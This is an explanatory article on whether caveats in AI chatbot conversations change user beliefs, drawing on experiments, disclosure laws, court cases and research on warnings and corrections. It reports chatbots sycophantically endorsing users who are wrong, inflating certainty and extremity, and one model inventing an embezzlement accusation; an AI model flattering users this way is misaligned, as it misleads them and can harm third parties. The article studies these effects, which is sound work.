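# Do caveats in AI conversations change what users believe?

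## What a caveat is and what it is meant to change

In a conversation with an AI chatbot, a caveat is any statement in or around the chat meant to reduce the user's trust in a reply or in the chatbot itself, or to make that trust more selective. Some caveats appear in the chatbot's replies, and the company that runs the chatbot displays others on the screen. It takes experiments to find out whether caveats change what users believe, and the hard case is a conversation in which everything else tells users they are right.

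Suppose Ruth, an office worker, tells a chatbot that a colleague deliberately left her off a meeting invitation to push her out of a project. She has little evidence. The chatbot replies that her frustration makes sense and that this kind of exclusion often starts small. She adds that the colleague's last email was curt, and the chatbot answers that a pattern is forming. When she asks whether to complain to their manager, the chatbot drafts the complaint, praises her for trusting her instincts, and ends with "but I am only an AI."

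We have to decide what a caveat should change before we can tell whether it works. Ruth could read that clause, agree with it, think slightly less of the chatbot, and stay just as sure that her colleague is plotting against her. She could become less sure and send the complaint anyway. She could also drop the whole idea, which would be a bad result if the colleague really did leave her off on purpose.

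Ruth's chat is an affirming dialogue, a conversation in which the chatbot mostly endorses the user's views, actions or self-image. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user whether or not this is warranted. An affirming dialogue need not be sycophantic, because there may be nothing wrong with agreeing with a user who is right.

### Kinds of caveat

Caveats differ in what information they carry. Here are the main kinds, with wording that would fit Ruth's chat.

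| Kind | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identity reminder | The speaker is an AI and not a person | "I am only an AI." |
| Intent disclosure | What the operator has set the chatbot up to make the user think or do | "This chatbot has instructions to encourage formal complaints." |
| Sycophancy warning | The chatbot may agree with the user even when the user is wrong | "This chatbot may take your side even if you are mistaken." |
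| General error warning | The system can make mistakes, with no indication of where | "AI can make mistakes." |
| Hedge | One particular claim is uncertain | "I'm not sure, but he may have done it on purpose." |

An identity reminder, which some laws require, gives Ruth no information about her colleague and probably nothing new about the chatbot. A general error warning applies equally to every reply, so it cannot help her identify which one to doubt. A sycophancy warning is more useful in theory because it indicates that any error will lean towards what she already thinks, which she could correct for. An intent disclosure also indicates a direction. A hedge is the only kind of caveat that applies to a specific claim.

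Caveats also appear in two places. The interface shows a banner caveat before or above the chat, while the chatbot gives an in-turn caveat as part of a reply, as it did to Ruth. A user typically reads a banner before there is anything to doubt. An in-turn caveat comes from the same chatbot as the affirmation, often in the same reply, and can refer to what the user has just said. These differences matter because most experiments so far have tested banners.

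### Trust, belief and action

Researchers who test caveats measure three kinds of results, and much of the confusion about whether caveats work comes from using one as a proxy for another.

A perception outcome measures what the user thinks of the chatbot, such as how far Ruth trusts it or how objective she thinks it is. A belief outcome measures what she thinks about the subject discussed, which here is whether her colleague acted on purpose and whether she is in the right. Reliance is whether her decision, in this case about sending the complaint, follows the chatbot's answer. Perception outcomes are easy to collect because a couple of rating questions after the chat are enough. But a drop in trust is not evidence of a change in belief unless researchers have also measured the belief.

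Even a change in belief is not necessarily an improvement. When a question has a known answer, the standard is calibration, which is how closely people's confidence matches how often they are right. About 80% of the statements that a well-calibrated person is 80% sure of are true. A caveat that lowers everyone's confidence by ten percentage points will help people who were too sure and harm people whose confidence was about right. But measuring calibration requires known answers, and there is none for the motives of Ruth's colleague. Experiments on personal conflicts therefore use cruder measures, such as whether people feel more in the right after talking to one chatbot than after talking to another.

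### Reading the numbers

Nearly all the evidence comes from randomized experiments, in which researchers randomly assign people to different conditions, or "arms". One group might see a caveat and the other none. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so a later difference too large to be explained by chance must come from the caveat. Comparing users who noticed a banner with users who ignored it would not isolate the caveat's effect, because careful readers may have been more sceptical to begin with.

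Studies use different rating scales, so researchers often convert their results to a standardized effect size, written *d*:

*d* = (average in one arm − average in the other) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread around their average. *g* is *d* with a small correction for small samples, and it has the same interpretation. If *d* is 0.2, the average person in the higher group scores above about 58% of the lower group. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, although a small effect on each user can add up when a chatbot has millions of users.

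A 95% confidence interval shows the uncertainty around such an estimate. If researchers repeated a study many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* examines what happens when people see a chatbot as politically biased. In the arm with the stronger treatment, people rated the chatbot as less persuasive, with a *d* of −0.31 and an interval from −0.42 to −0.21. Their general trust in AI chatbots fell by much less, with a *d* of −0.10 and an interval from −0.17 to −0.04. Both intervals exclude zero, so the effects on these two perception outcomes are probably real. An interval that includes zero does not prove that there was no effect, and a wide one may be compatible with a sizeable effect in either direction.

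Measuring how much of a dialogue's effect a caveat removes also requires knowing what people would believe without the chatbot. For example, people in Ruth's position might put the chance that the colleague acted on purpose at 60% if they never open the chatbot, 75% after an affirming dialogue, and 72% after the same dialogue with a caveat. The caveat would then have removed 3 of the 15 points that the dialogue added. An experiment that compared only the two dialogues would find the 3-point difference, but it couldn't show whether that was most of the dialogue's effect or hardly any of it.

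### How far affirming chatbots move people

The most widely reported estimate of how much influence a caveat has to counter comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which *Science* published in extended form in 2026. They first measured how often 11 language models endorse what users have done, using about 3,000 open-ended requests for advice, more than 6,000 statements describing questionable actions, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. In all 2,000 posts, the forum had judged the poster to be at fault.

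Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports that the models endorsed the user 49% more often than humans did across the advice questions and the Reddit posts. The figures in the 2025 version suggest that this is a gap in percentage points, although Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* worded it as a ratio, "49 percent more likely than a human". On the advice questions, humans endorsed the user 39% of the time and the models did so around 86% of the time, which is 47 points higher and more than twice the human rate. On the Reddit posts, the human rate was zero by construction and the models cleared the user in 51% of cases. The average of the two gaps is 49 points.

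That rate covers only replies that explicitly endorsed or explicitly declined to endorse the user's action. On the advice questions, the typical model gave such a reply to fewer than a third of the prompts. For the Reddit posts, the researchers made the models answer with only a verdict. The models do lean heavily towards the user when they take sides, but the rate doesn't measure how often they take sides without being made to.

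The experiments on people are more directly relevant to caveats. In one, 804 participants read about a conflict posted on the Reddit forum, imagined themselves as the poster, and then read an AI reply that either approved or disapproved of their actions. In another, 800 participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers instructed the chatbot to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. Afterwards, participants rated how right they had been, on a scale from 1 to 7, and how willing they were to repair the relationship by apologizing, making amends or changing something about themselves.

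People who got the approving reply to the imagined conflict rated themselves 2.07 points more in the right (95% interval 1.75 to 2.39) and were 1.34 points less willing to repair things. In the live chats about real conflicts, the differences were smaller, at 1.03 points for being in the right (0.81 to 1.26) and 0.49 points for willingness to repair things (0.22 to 0.75). If the two live-chat groups were equal in size, the widths of these intervals imply a *d* of roughly 0.6 for being in the right and 0.25 for repair. Those are substantial effects for one short conversation about a real conflict.

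Participants in the same experiments trusted the approving chatbot more, by 6 to 9% depending on the measure, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. Stanford University reports that they called the two kinds of chatbot objective at the same rate. Dan Jurafsky, the senior researcher, says "Users are aware that models behave in sycophantic and flattering ways," but he thinks they miss the effect on themselves. If so, a sycophancy warning may tell many users something they already accept. Cheng and colleagues had suggested that later studies test disclaimers in the interface as a remedy. In the *Science* version, which had 2,405 participants over three experiments, the simplest kind of disclaimer, telling participants that the reply came from an AI, made no difference, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*.

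The comparison chatbot actively disapproved of the user, and there was no neutral arm, so some of the one-point gap must come from people in the disapproving arm becoming less sure they were right. The two experiments cannot show how much. The gap therefore does not measure how much an affirming chatbot alone inflates people's sense of being right.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) included a neutral comparison. Across three experiments with 3,285 people, some participants discussed gun control, abortion, immigration or universal healthcare with a chatbot instructed either to validate or to challenge their views. A control group chatted about owning dogs and cats (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*). The validating chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points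 more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points, while the challenging one made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme, according to *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025).

Affirmation therefore accounted for a little over half of the difference between the two chatbots. If the same were true for personal conflicts, an affirming chatbot would add about half a point on the seven-point scale in the live chats, rather than a full point. This estimate is a guess because it applies a result from one domain to another, but it is probably closer than the full point to the effect a caveat would have to counteract.

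In the same experiments, participants saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased. They perceived bias when a chatbot disagreed with them, so their perceptions were no guide to which chatbot was distorting their views. The chatbot that researchers had told to agree with users made attitudes significantly more extreme, but GPT-4o without special instructions did not.

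In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested how an ordinary chatbot affects ordinary decisions. They gave 1,510 people ten tasks each from a set of 30 standard economics tasks, such as dividing savings between a safe account and a stock fund, forecasting a company's earnings, or deciding how much money to give a stranger. For each task, participants said which way they were leaning and were then randomly assigned to decide straight away, talk first to a chatbot with an ordinary friendly manner, or talk first to one with an added instruction to make them feel confident in their leaning.

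The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that favoured the user's leaning than one that didn't, and 62% of the arguments it raised favoured that leaning. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% predicted that such a chatbot would push people further in the direction they already leaned.

Chatting with the ordinary chatbot brought people who leaned towards a higher choice closer to those who leaned towards a lower one. Without a chat, the two groups ended up 1.03 standard deviations apart. After a chat, the first group came down by 0.113 and the second went up by 0.103, so the gap shrank by 0.216, about a fifth. It shrank significantly in 10 of the 30 tasks and grew in one, only marginally. Part of the average reduction comes from tasks with just two options, where any wavering pulls the groups together more or less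 mechanically. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced the choices in those tasks with ratings of certainty, the estimated reduction fell to 0.134. The evidence is weaker for beliefs than for choices, because people's confidence that the right answer lay on the side they had leaned towards did not change detectably.

Their explanation is that the ordinary chatbot flattered people but also mentioned things they had overlooked. On tasks with a correct answer, it reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations. The chatbot with the added instruction left choices about where they would have been with no chat. So sycophancy did pull people towards their leanings, by roughly 0.18 standard deviations between the two chatbots, but the ordinary chatbot's useful information more than made up for it.

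These results conflict less with the others than they first appear to. Few people's self-image depends much on a savings decision, and Conlon and Schwardmann expect that sycophancy could do more damage in matters of identity or ego. A quarrel with a friend is such a matter, and Cheng and colleagues found that commercial models endorse users in these quarrels about as readily as the chatbot built for the experiment. Rathje and colleagues found that one-sided facts made attitudes more extreme, while validation did not. Similarly, Conlon and Schwardmann found that the share of supporting arguments predicted people's choices better than flattery did. If the same holds for Ruth, her chatbot would have influenced her more by talking of a pattern than by praising her instincts.

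In the economic tasks, a warning that led participants to ignore the ordinary chatbot altogether would have made their answers worse. The chatbot with the added instruction is a better target for a warning because it reduced errors by less than the ordinary one, though the difference was not always statistically clear, and raised people's certainty by more.

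## What laws, courts and AI companies ask of a caveat

A company that runs a chatbot like Ruth's in Europe, California or New York may be legally required to give users a caveat, and in all three places it can comply by telling them they are talking to a machine. The rules cover when the notice must appear and how visible it must be, but they don't require the company to find out whether the notice changed how much people trusted the chatbot, or what they believed after using it. Courts sometimes consider what a particular person believed, but only after something has gone wrong.

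### The notices companies have to give

The EU's rule is Article 50 of its AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. California and New York have laws on companion chatbots, roughly those that can sustain something like a relationship with the user. China's Cyberspace Administration published a draft rule on human-like AI services in December 2025. The table compares that draft with the European Commission's *Article 50*, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Section 1702* (2025).

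| Rule | What the notice must convey | When | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50 | The person is interacting with an AI system (no set wording) | At the first interaction at the latest | Everyone, unless it is obvious |
| California, SB 243 | The chatbot is "artificially generated and not human" | No set time | Everyone, if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human |
| California, SB 243, extra duty for minors | The chatbot is an AI, with reminders of this and to take a break | Reminders at least every three hours | Users the company knows are under 18 |
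| New York, Section 1702 | The user is not communicating with a human | At the start, though not more than once a day, and at least every three hours in a long session | Every user of an AI companion |
| China, 2025 draft | The user is interacting with an AI, with a prompt to pause after two hours | At first use, at each new login, and when the user shows signs of over-dependence | Every user |

Everything in the table is an identity reminder except the prompts to take a break. SB 243 adds one other caveat, a statement to all users that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. No rule in the table requires a company to warn Ruth that its chatbot may take her side when she is wrong. She might get no notice at all under Article 50's exception for obvious cases, because someone who deliberately opens a well-known chatbot can hardly mistake it for a person. The European Commission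 wants that exception read narrowly, according to its page of answers for companies, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

European lawmakers did want the notice to have an effect. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, say it is meant to help people avoid relying too much on AI and "calibrate their trust". A reminder that the user is talking to an AI is poorly suited to that because, like a general error warning, it doesn't show which replies to doubt. It could still correct a different mistake, such as thinking that a human is offering sympathy.

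Under the guidelines, a company can't rely on a line in its terms and conditions, a general statement that "Services on this website use AI", or an ambiguous label such as "assistant". One prominent notice at the start is usually enough, partly because people stop seeing notices that appear too often, which the Commission calls "banner blindness". The Commission expects repeated reminders in riskier settings, including AI companions, conversations with people in distress, and health, legal or financial advice. The chatbot must also identify itself when a user asks what it is or seems confused about it. A company that ignores Article 50 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small firms. But a company could meet all these standards even if its users read the notice and didn't act on it.

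New York's reminder rests on a more specific theory. Alex Bores, a member of the state assembly, accepts that users already know they are talking to AI. In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, he argues that they start to treat it like a human anyway, and that a reminder interrupts the process of "developing feelings and emotional attachment". Researchers could test that claim, but a company that shows the reminder complies with the law even if the reminder doesn't interrupt that process. If a company omits it, the state's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day, according to Manatt's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

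The three-hour interval also suits emotional attachment better than affirmation. Ruth's chat might take ten minutes, so she would see the notice only once, at the start. The eight-round chats in which Cheng and colleagues found large differences would probably have ended long before a second notice was due. The Chinese draft handles this better because one of its reminders depends on the user's behavior, not only on elapsed time.

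SB 243 also requires companies to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. From July 2027, companies must report each year how many referrals they made and describe their protocols. The law bars them from including anything else, so the reports won't show how many people sought help after a referral.

### Rules about the conversation itself

For children, New York has gone beyond notices. On 28 October 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027 and prohibits twelve kinds of chatbot feature for users under 18. One of them is output that engages in "flattery or sycophancy with the user". The law covers most chatbots that give ongoing, adaptive replies, including general-purpose ones, and companies must check users' ages before offering these features to anyone. It makes no exception for a chatbot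 that flatters minors and then warns them about it. Companies can't avoid the law with a waiver in their terms, and penalties run up to $25,000 per violation.

The law doesn't define flattery or sycophancy, which is its weak point. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told LaCasse that the prohibitions are "broadly worded and somewhat undefined" (*New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). A company that can't tell flattery from deserved agreement may make its chatbot colder towards children who are right. Adults in New York will still get the identity reminder, which the new law leaves in place.

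In September 2026, California went beyond notices with SB 1119. Companies must still tell children that they are interacting with AI, but they must also assess risks to children, submit to independent audits, and by default limit children to an hour of continuous use and two hours a day, according to Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026). LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) shows that the Act amends the section of SB 243 that contains the notices, so a company should check the three-hour rule for minors against the final text. According to Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), the Californian law also requires companies to show how they tried to eliminate the risks they found. The independent audits could in principle examine whether a caveat works, which none of the notice rules provides for.

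### What a caveat is worth in court

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for wrong information from its chatbot. Jake Moffatt had asked about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. According to the chatbot, customers could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Its answer linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which did not allow refunds for travel that had already taken place. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct information on that page, and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

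The tribunal rejected both arguments and awarded about CA$650 in damages. It saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the airline's website was accurate and another was not. The claim succeeded because Moffatt had reasonably believed the chatbot and spent money relying on it. The decision suggests that a correction one click away is a weak defence, but it doesn't bind other courts, and it leaves open whether an explicit error warning beside the chat would have changed the outcome.

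Disclaimers helped OpenAI win *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia court decided in May 2025. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had given ChatGPT a link to a lawsuit and asked for a summary. ChatGPT invented an accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled money, and Walters sued for defamation. The judge concluded that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as a statement of fact. ChatGPT had first replied that it could not open the link, and OpenAI's terms and interface warned that the system made mistakes. Riehl did not believe the accusation and established within about an hour and a half that it was false.

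The judge also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault and that he could not recover damages. Either finding alone would have defeated the claim, so the ruling does not establish that disclaimers defeat defamation claims. Riehl's disbelief does not show that the warnings worked, either. He had pasted parts of the real lawsuit into ChatGPT earlier and was able to check the claim, so he might have rejected it without any warning. Judges apply the legal standard of the "reasonable reader" without measuring what readers of a given disclaimer go on to believe.

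Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI was the most direct test of a notice on a companion chatbot. She sued after the death of her 14-year-old son, who had talked at length with the app's characters. The app displayed a notice that everything the characters said was made up. A federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed in May 2025, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided how much the notice mattered. The next test may come from the eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026. As Levy reports, they accuse it of deceiving adults as well as harming children, and OpenAI's disclaimers are likely to come up in its defence.

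New York's Senate Bill 7263 would stop chatbots from giving advice that only licensed professionals may give. Companies would have to tell users they were dealing with an AI, but doing so would not protect the companies from claims for damages, according to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*. The bill had reached its third reading in the state senate by 4 March 2026, according to the law firm Dechert. Under the EU guidelines on Article 50, giving the required notice likewise doesn't make an otherwise unlawful system lawful.

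### What companies tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents on how their models should behave, and these set a more demanding standard for caveats than the notice laws do. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec include a rule of thumb that the model should express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, influence what the user does. The "but I am only an AI" at the end of Ruth's complaint fails that test because it gives her no reason to act differently, whereas "I have only heard your side, and one curt email is weak evidence" would pass.

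OpenAI has also treated hedging as having a downside. The first version of its Model Spec, from May 2024, ranked a confident right answer above a hedged right answer, and a hedged wrong answer above a confident wrong one. Similarly, in the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and open about its confidence, and lists needless caveats among the familiar failings of an over-cautious model. Both documents are statements of intent, so they aren't evidence of how often the models' caveats meet the standard or whether users respond to them.

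Medical disclaimers have nearly disappeared from AI models' replies. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025), Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou asked successive generations of models 500 medical questions and had them interpret mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin conditions. They counted a disclaimer only if the model acknowledged in some way that it was not qualified to give medical advice. Suggesting a visit to a doctor was not enough. The share of answers to the medical questions with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to just under 1% in 2025. For the images, it fell from 19.6% in 2023 to about 1%.

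The drop in medical disclaimers is hard to explain if companies add caveats only to protect themselves, since medical advice is an obvious source of lawsuits. Companies may have decided that disclaimers annoyed users, that their terms of use gave them enough legal protection, or that better models needed fewer warnings. The study doesn't show which explanation is right. It also didn't measure how disclaimers affected patients, so we can't tell whether the missing ones had been useful.

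### Protective caveats and liability caveats

SB 243 requires the general notice only where a reasonable person would think the chatbot was human. In *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025), the law firm Skadden suggests that companies may want to give the notice even if they believe many users already know the chatbot isn't human, since they could otherwise risk civil claims. A user injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

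Companies add liability caveats to improve their position in a dispute, and protective caveats to change what users believe or do. The same words can serve both purposes. For example, ChatGPT's reply that it could not open Riehl's link gave him useful information and was later useful to OpenAI as evidence.

If a large, careful experiment found that a caveat changed no belief or decision, a company that had added it to protect users would have a reason to reword, move or replace it, while a company that had added it only to protect itself would leave it as it was. Before running any experiment, someone choosing a caveat can ask colleagues what they would do after such a result. Their answers show which purpose dominates and whether anyone intends to act on the results.

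There are also good reasons to keep a notice that changes no beliefs. The Commission's guidelines mention personal autonomy and human dignity, and Ruth arguably has a right to know that the sympathy she is getting comes from a machine, even if knowing this doesn't change what she thinks. Notices also help with accountability, because a regulator can check in minutes whether one appears. A duty to change beliefs would be much harder to enforce and could reward companies for frightening users away from correct answers. A company that keeps an ineffective identity reminder may therefore be acting in good faith, but it can't cite the reminder as a safeguard against a chatbot that agrees with everything Ruth says.

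## What earlier research on warnings and corrections predicts

A company that wants its caveats to protect users can learn from decades of experiments on product labels, security alerts, financial disclosures and news corrections. Hardly any of these experiments involved a conversation, let alone an affirming one, but they show when a warning changes what people believe. Each of those conditions gives a prediction about caveats like the one at the end of Ruth's complaint.

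### From noticing a label to acting on it

Researchers who study warnings usually treat a warning's effect as depending on a series of steps. A person has to notice a label, understand it, believe it, feel some reason to act on it, and then act. *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) describes a model of this kind and reviews the evidence behind it. If 80% of people got through each of five steps, only about a third would act on the label.

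*The effectiveness of warning labels for consumers* (2017) is a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of earlier studies) of 243 effect sizes from 66 articles. It reports effects as correlations (*r*), where 0 means no effect and 1 a perfect relationship. Labels urging people to reduce or quit something had an effect of 0.32 on attention and 0.37 on comprehension, but only 0.22 on judgment and 0.18 on behavior. With two groups of equal size, an *r* of 0.18 equals a *d* of about 0.37. These labels do affect judgment and behavior, but someone who measured only attention and comprehension would overestimate how much.

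Labels about using a product safely had a similar effect on judgment (0.21) but a much larger one on behavior (0.39). A likely reason is that safety labels give people something easy to do, such as putting on gloves, whereas a drinker who heeds the label on a wine bottle has to give up something enjoyable. Agreement from a chatbot is enjoyable too, so a caveat that only tells users to trust it less probably works more like the wine label. If Ruth's caveat suggested a small, concrete step, such as checking who else was missing from the invitation, it would be more likely to change what she does, even if it changed her opinion no more.

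Wogalter and colleagues recommend four parts for a warning: a signal word such as "caution", the hazard, its consequences, and what to do about it. "AI can make mistakes" covers only the hazard, and does so vaguely. A fuller caveat for Ruth might be: "I have heard one side, and one curt email is weak evidence. If I'm wrong, you could accuse a colleague of something that didn't happen. Ask how the invitation list was made before you send this."

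Wogalter and colleagues also conclude that warnings work best when they are close to the hazard in time and space. In one experiment they review, 98% of people noticed a warning on the file cabinet they were using. In a chat, the hazard is the affirming reply, so a banner that Ruth saw before typing her first message is too far from it. But noticing a warning is the easiest step, and good placement doesn't guarantee the others.

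### What repetition does

People pay less attention to even a well-placed warning when they see it often, an effect known as habituation. For *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues scanned people's brains and tracked their eyes as they looked at computer security warnings over a five-day working week. Attention fell over the week and recovered only partly between days. In an earlier brain-scanning experiment, activity in visual areas dropped sharply by the second time people saw a warning, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier's *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers*.

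Vance and his co-authors also ran a three-week field experiment with people installing apps on their mobile devices. People heeded the permission warnings less and less, but the decline was much slower when the warnings kept changing in appearance. BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018) puts the benefit of such changes at 20%. Changing the content can help as well. Wogalter and colleagues report that people learned more about the hazards of alcohol from several rotating labels than from a single fixed one.

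Habituation also makes people miss new information. In one experiment that Vance and colleagues review, users saw the same dialog box many times in quick succession, and only 14% noticed straight away when its message changed. If a chatbot ends every reply with a stock caveat, users may therefore miss the one that matters. Unlike a printed label, a chatbot can word each caveat differently, but users might still learn to skip the last sentence. Earlier research suggests that a few caveats, placed where the risk is high, would work better than one in every reply.

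### Disclosing a bias

A sycophancy warning discloses a bias, much as a financial adviser discloses a commission. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested whether such disclosures help the person who receives the advice. Participants looked briefly at a jar of coins from a distance, then estimated its value with advice from someone who had examined it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others when it was high. The researchers told only some of the estimators about the incentive for high estimates.

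Advisers with an incentive to exaggerate suggested about $20 on average when the incentive was secret, and about $24 when the estimators knew about it. Estimators who knew discounted the advice more, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration. They earned less than estimators who didn't know, and their advisers earned more.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, found two reasons for the advisers' behavior. Some exaggerated because they expected listeners to discount their advice. Others felt morally licensed to exaggerate because disclosure had warned the listener. The researchers also found that showing listeners unbiased advice alongside the biased advice helped them correct for the bias. People who know only that a number is too high still have to guess by how much, and they tend to stay near it.

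The half about listeners applies more directly to chatbots. If Ruth learns that the chatbot tends to take users' side, she knows which way to adjust but not how far, so she will probably adjust too little. Feelings of moral license have no obvious counterpart in a language model, but they might in the company behind it. A team that has just added a sycophancy warning could feel less pressure to reduce the sycophancy itself. This is a guess, and an experiment on users alone could not detect this effect.

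In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted advisers less after the advisers disclosed a conflict of interest, yet were more likely to follow their advice. People felt pressure to comply because refusing would have looked like an accusation of dishonesty. The pressure eased when someone other than the adviser made the disclosure or when people could decide in private. Users may feel little of this pressure with a chatbot, but the study shows that disclosure can make people warier of advice while increasing their reliance on it.

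Other experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that this is often because the laboratory set-up makes it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Doctors with a conflict of interest usually believe their own advice, and patients can tell. A sycophantic chatbot is more like these doctors, because nothing in a warm, fluent reply marks it as biased. A sycophancy warning should therefore work less well in an ordinary chat than in an experiment where the bias is blatant.

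### Why corrections leave something behind

The warnings discussed so far were about a product or an adviser. Research on corrections is about a specific claim that people have already accepted, which is closer to Ruth's situation once the chatbot has drafted her complaint.

The central finding of earlier research on corrections is the continued influence effect, in which information keeps affecting people's judgment after they have accepted that it is false. The standard experiment comes from Johnson and Seifert (1994). Participants read a series of short reports about a warehouse fire. An early report blames the fire on volatile materials left carelessly in a closet, and a later one corrects this by stating that the closet was empty. Participants then answer questions that require inference, such as why the fire was so intense. Many remember the correction but still mention the volatile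 materials in their answers.

Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang (2010) used the same design to test warnings. They gave 125 students 14 short messages about a minibus crash. The fourth message described the passengers as elderly people on their way back to a nursing home. For all but one group, the eleventh message withdrew this. One group learned instead who the passengers really were, a college hockey team coming back from a victory party. Two other groups got a warning before reading. The general warning was that the media sometimes fail to check facts. The specific warning described the continued influence effect, gave two real examples of it, and asked students not to rely on outdated information. The researchers then scored each student from 0 to 20 on how often their answers relied on the passengers being elderly.

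| What students received | Average references to elderly passengers |
|---|---|
| No retraction | 5.06 |
| Retraction only | 4.04 |
| General warning, then retraction | 3.36 |
| Specific warning, then retraction | 2.12 |
| Retraction with the alternative (hockey players) | 2.22 |

The retraction alone reduced references by about a fifth, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The specific warning and the alternative each reduced them by more than half. In a second experiment, combining the two lowered the average to 1.04 references, compared with 4.64 without a retraction. Even then, 17 of 42 students referred to elderly passengers at least once. Students who had never read about elderly passengers made no such references, so the remaining ones must have come from the corrected message.

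The first experiment had only 25 students in each group, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The general warning worked better among students who remembered the retraction, and in that group the researchers could no longer distinguish its effect from that of the specific warning. A general warning may help people who later notice a correction and connect it to the warning, but users can't make that connection in a chat that contains a general error warning and no correction.

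The usual explanation for why the alternative works is that people build a mental model of an event, in which each part explains another. The passengers' age explained why they struggled to get out of the bus. A bare retraction removes that explanation and leaves a gap, and people seem to prefer a discredited explanation to none. The alternative, that the passengers were hockey players who had been drinking, fills the gap by giving another reason they struggled.

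Ruth has a model too, in which her colleague's hostility explains both the missing invitation and the curt email. "I may be wrong about this" gives her no other explanation for them. "The organizer may have reused an old invitation list" would explain the missing invitation. But the students read about the hockey players as an established fact, and a chatbot can offer Ruth only a possibility, which may fill the gap less well. The chatbot would probably have to supply the explanation itself. In later work, Johnson and Seifert asked readers to come up with their own alternatives. The readers did so easily but relied on the retracted information as much as before, which suggests that caveats such as "consider other explanations" may not help much.

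The leftover effect can be small. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) pooled 32 studies with 6,527 people and found that misinformation still had an average effect after correction, but only a small one (*r* of about 0.05). Corrections worked less well when people had met the misinformation several times, when it came from a credible source, or when the correction came late. All three could apply to Ruth, who has heard about the supposed pattern over several turns. Corrections worked better when they came from the source of the misinformation, which favors in-turn caveats over banners.

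### What happens with time

A caveat can lower belief at first and make no difference a few weeks later. In 1951 Hovland and Weiss had people read articles attributed to either a trustworthy or an untrustworthy source. Initially, the trustworthy source was much more persuasive. After four weeks the difference had largely gone, because readers of the untrustworthy source had moved towards its position. Psychologists call this the sleeper effect, and the usual explanation is that people forget the reason to doubt a message (the "discounting cue") faster than the message itself.

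*The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, a meta-analysis by Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), found the effect mainly when the arguments were strong, when the cue at first suppressed most of their influence, and when people got the cue after the message. An effective caveat at the end of a persuasive chat fits these conditions well. A week later, Ruth may remember that her colleague's behavior showed a pattern but forget the chatbot's caveat about it.

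Research on headlines, by contrast, suggests that corrections work better after reading than before. Brashier and colleagues (2021), in *Timing Matters When Correcting Fake News*, marked headlines as true or false before, during or after people read them, and tested everyone a week later. Marking the headlines afterwards reduced errors by 25%, compared with 9% during reading and 6% beforehand. *A Comparison of Prebunking and Debunking Interventions for Implied versus Explicit Misinformation* also found that correcting misinformation afterwards worked better than warning people in advance, although both helped. First Draft, however, prefers prevention in *The psychology of misinformation*, partly because even good corrections can wear off within a week.

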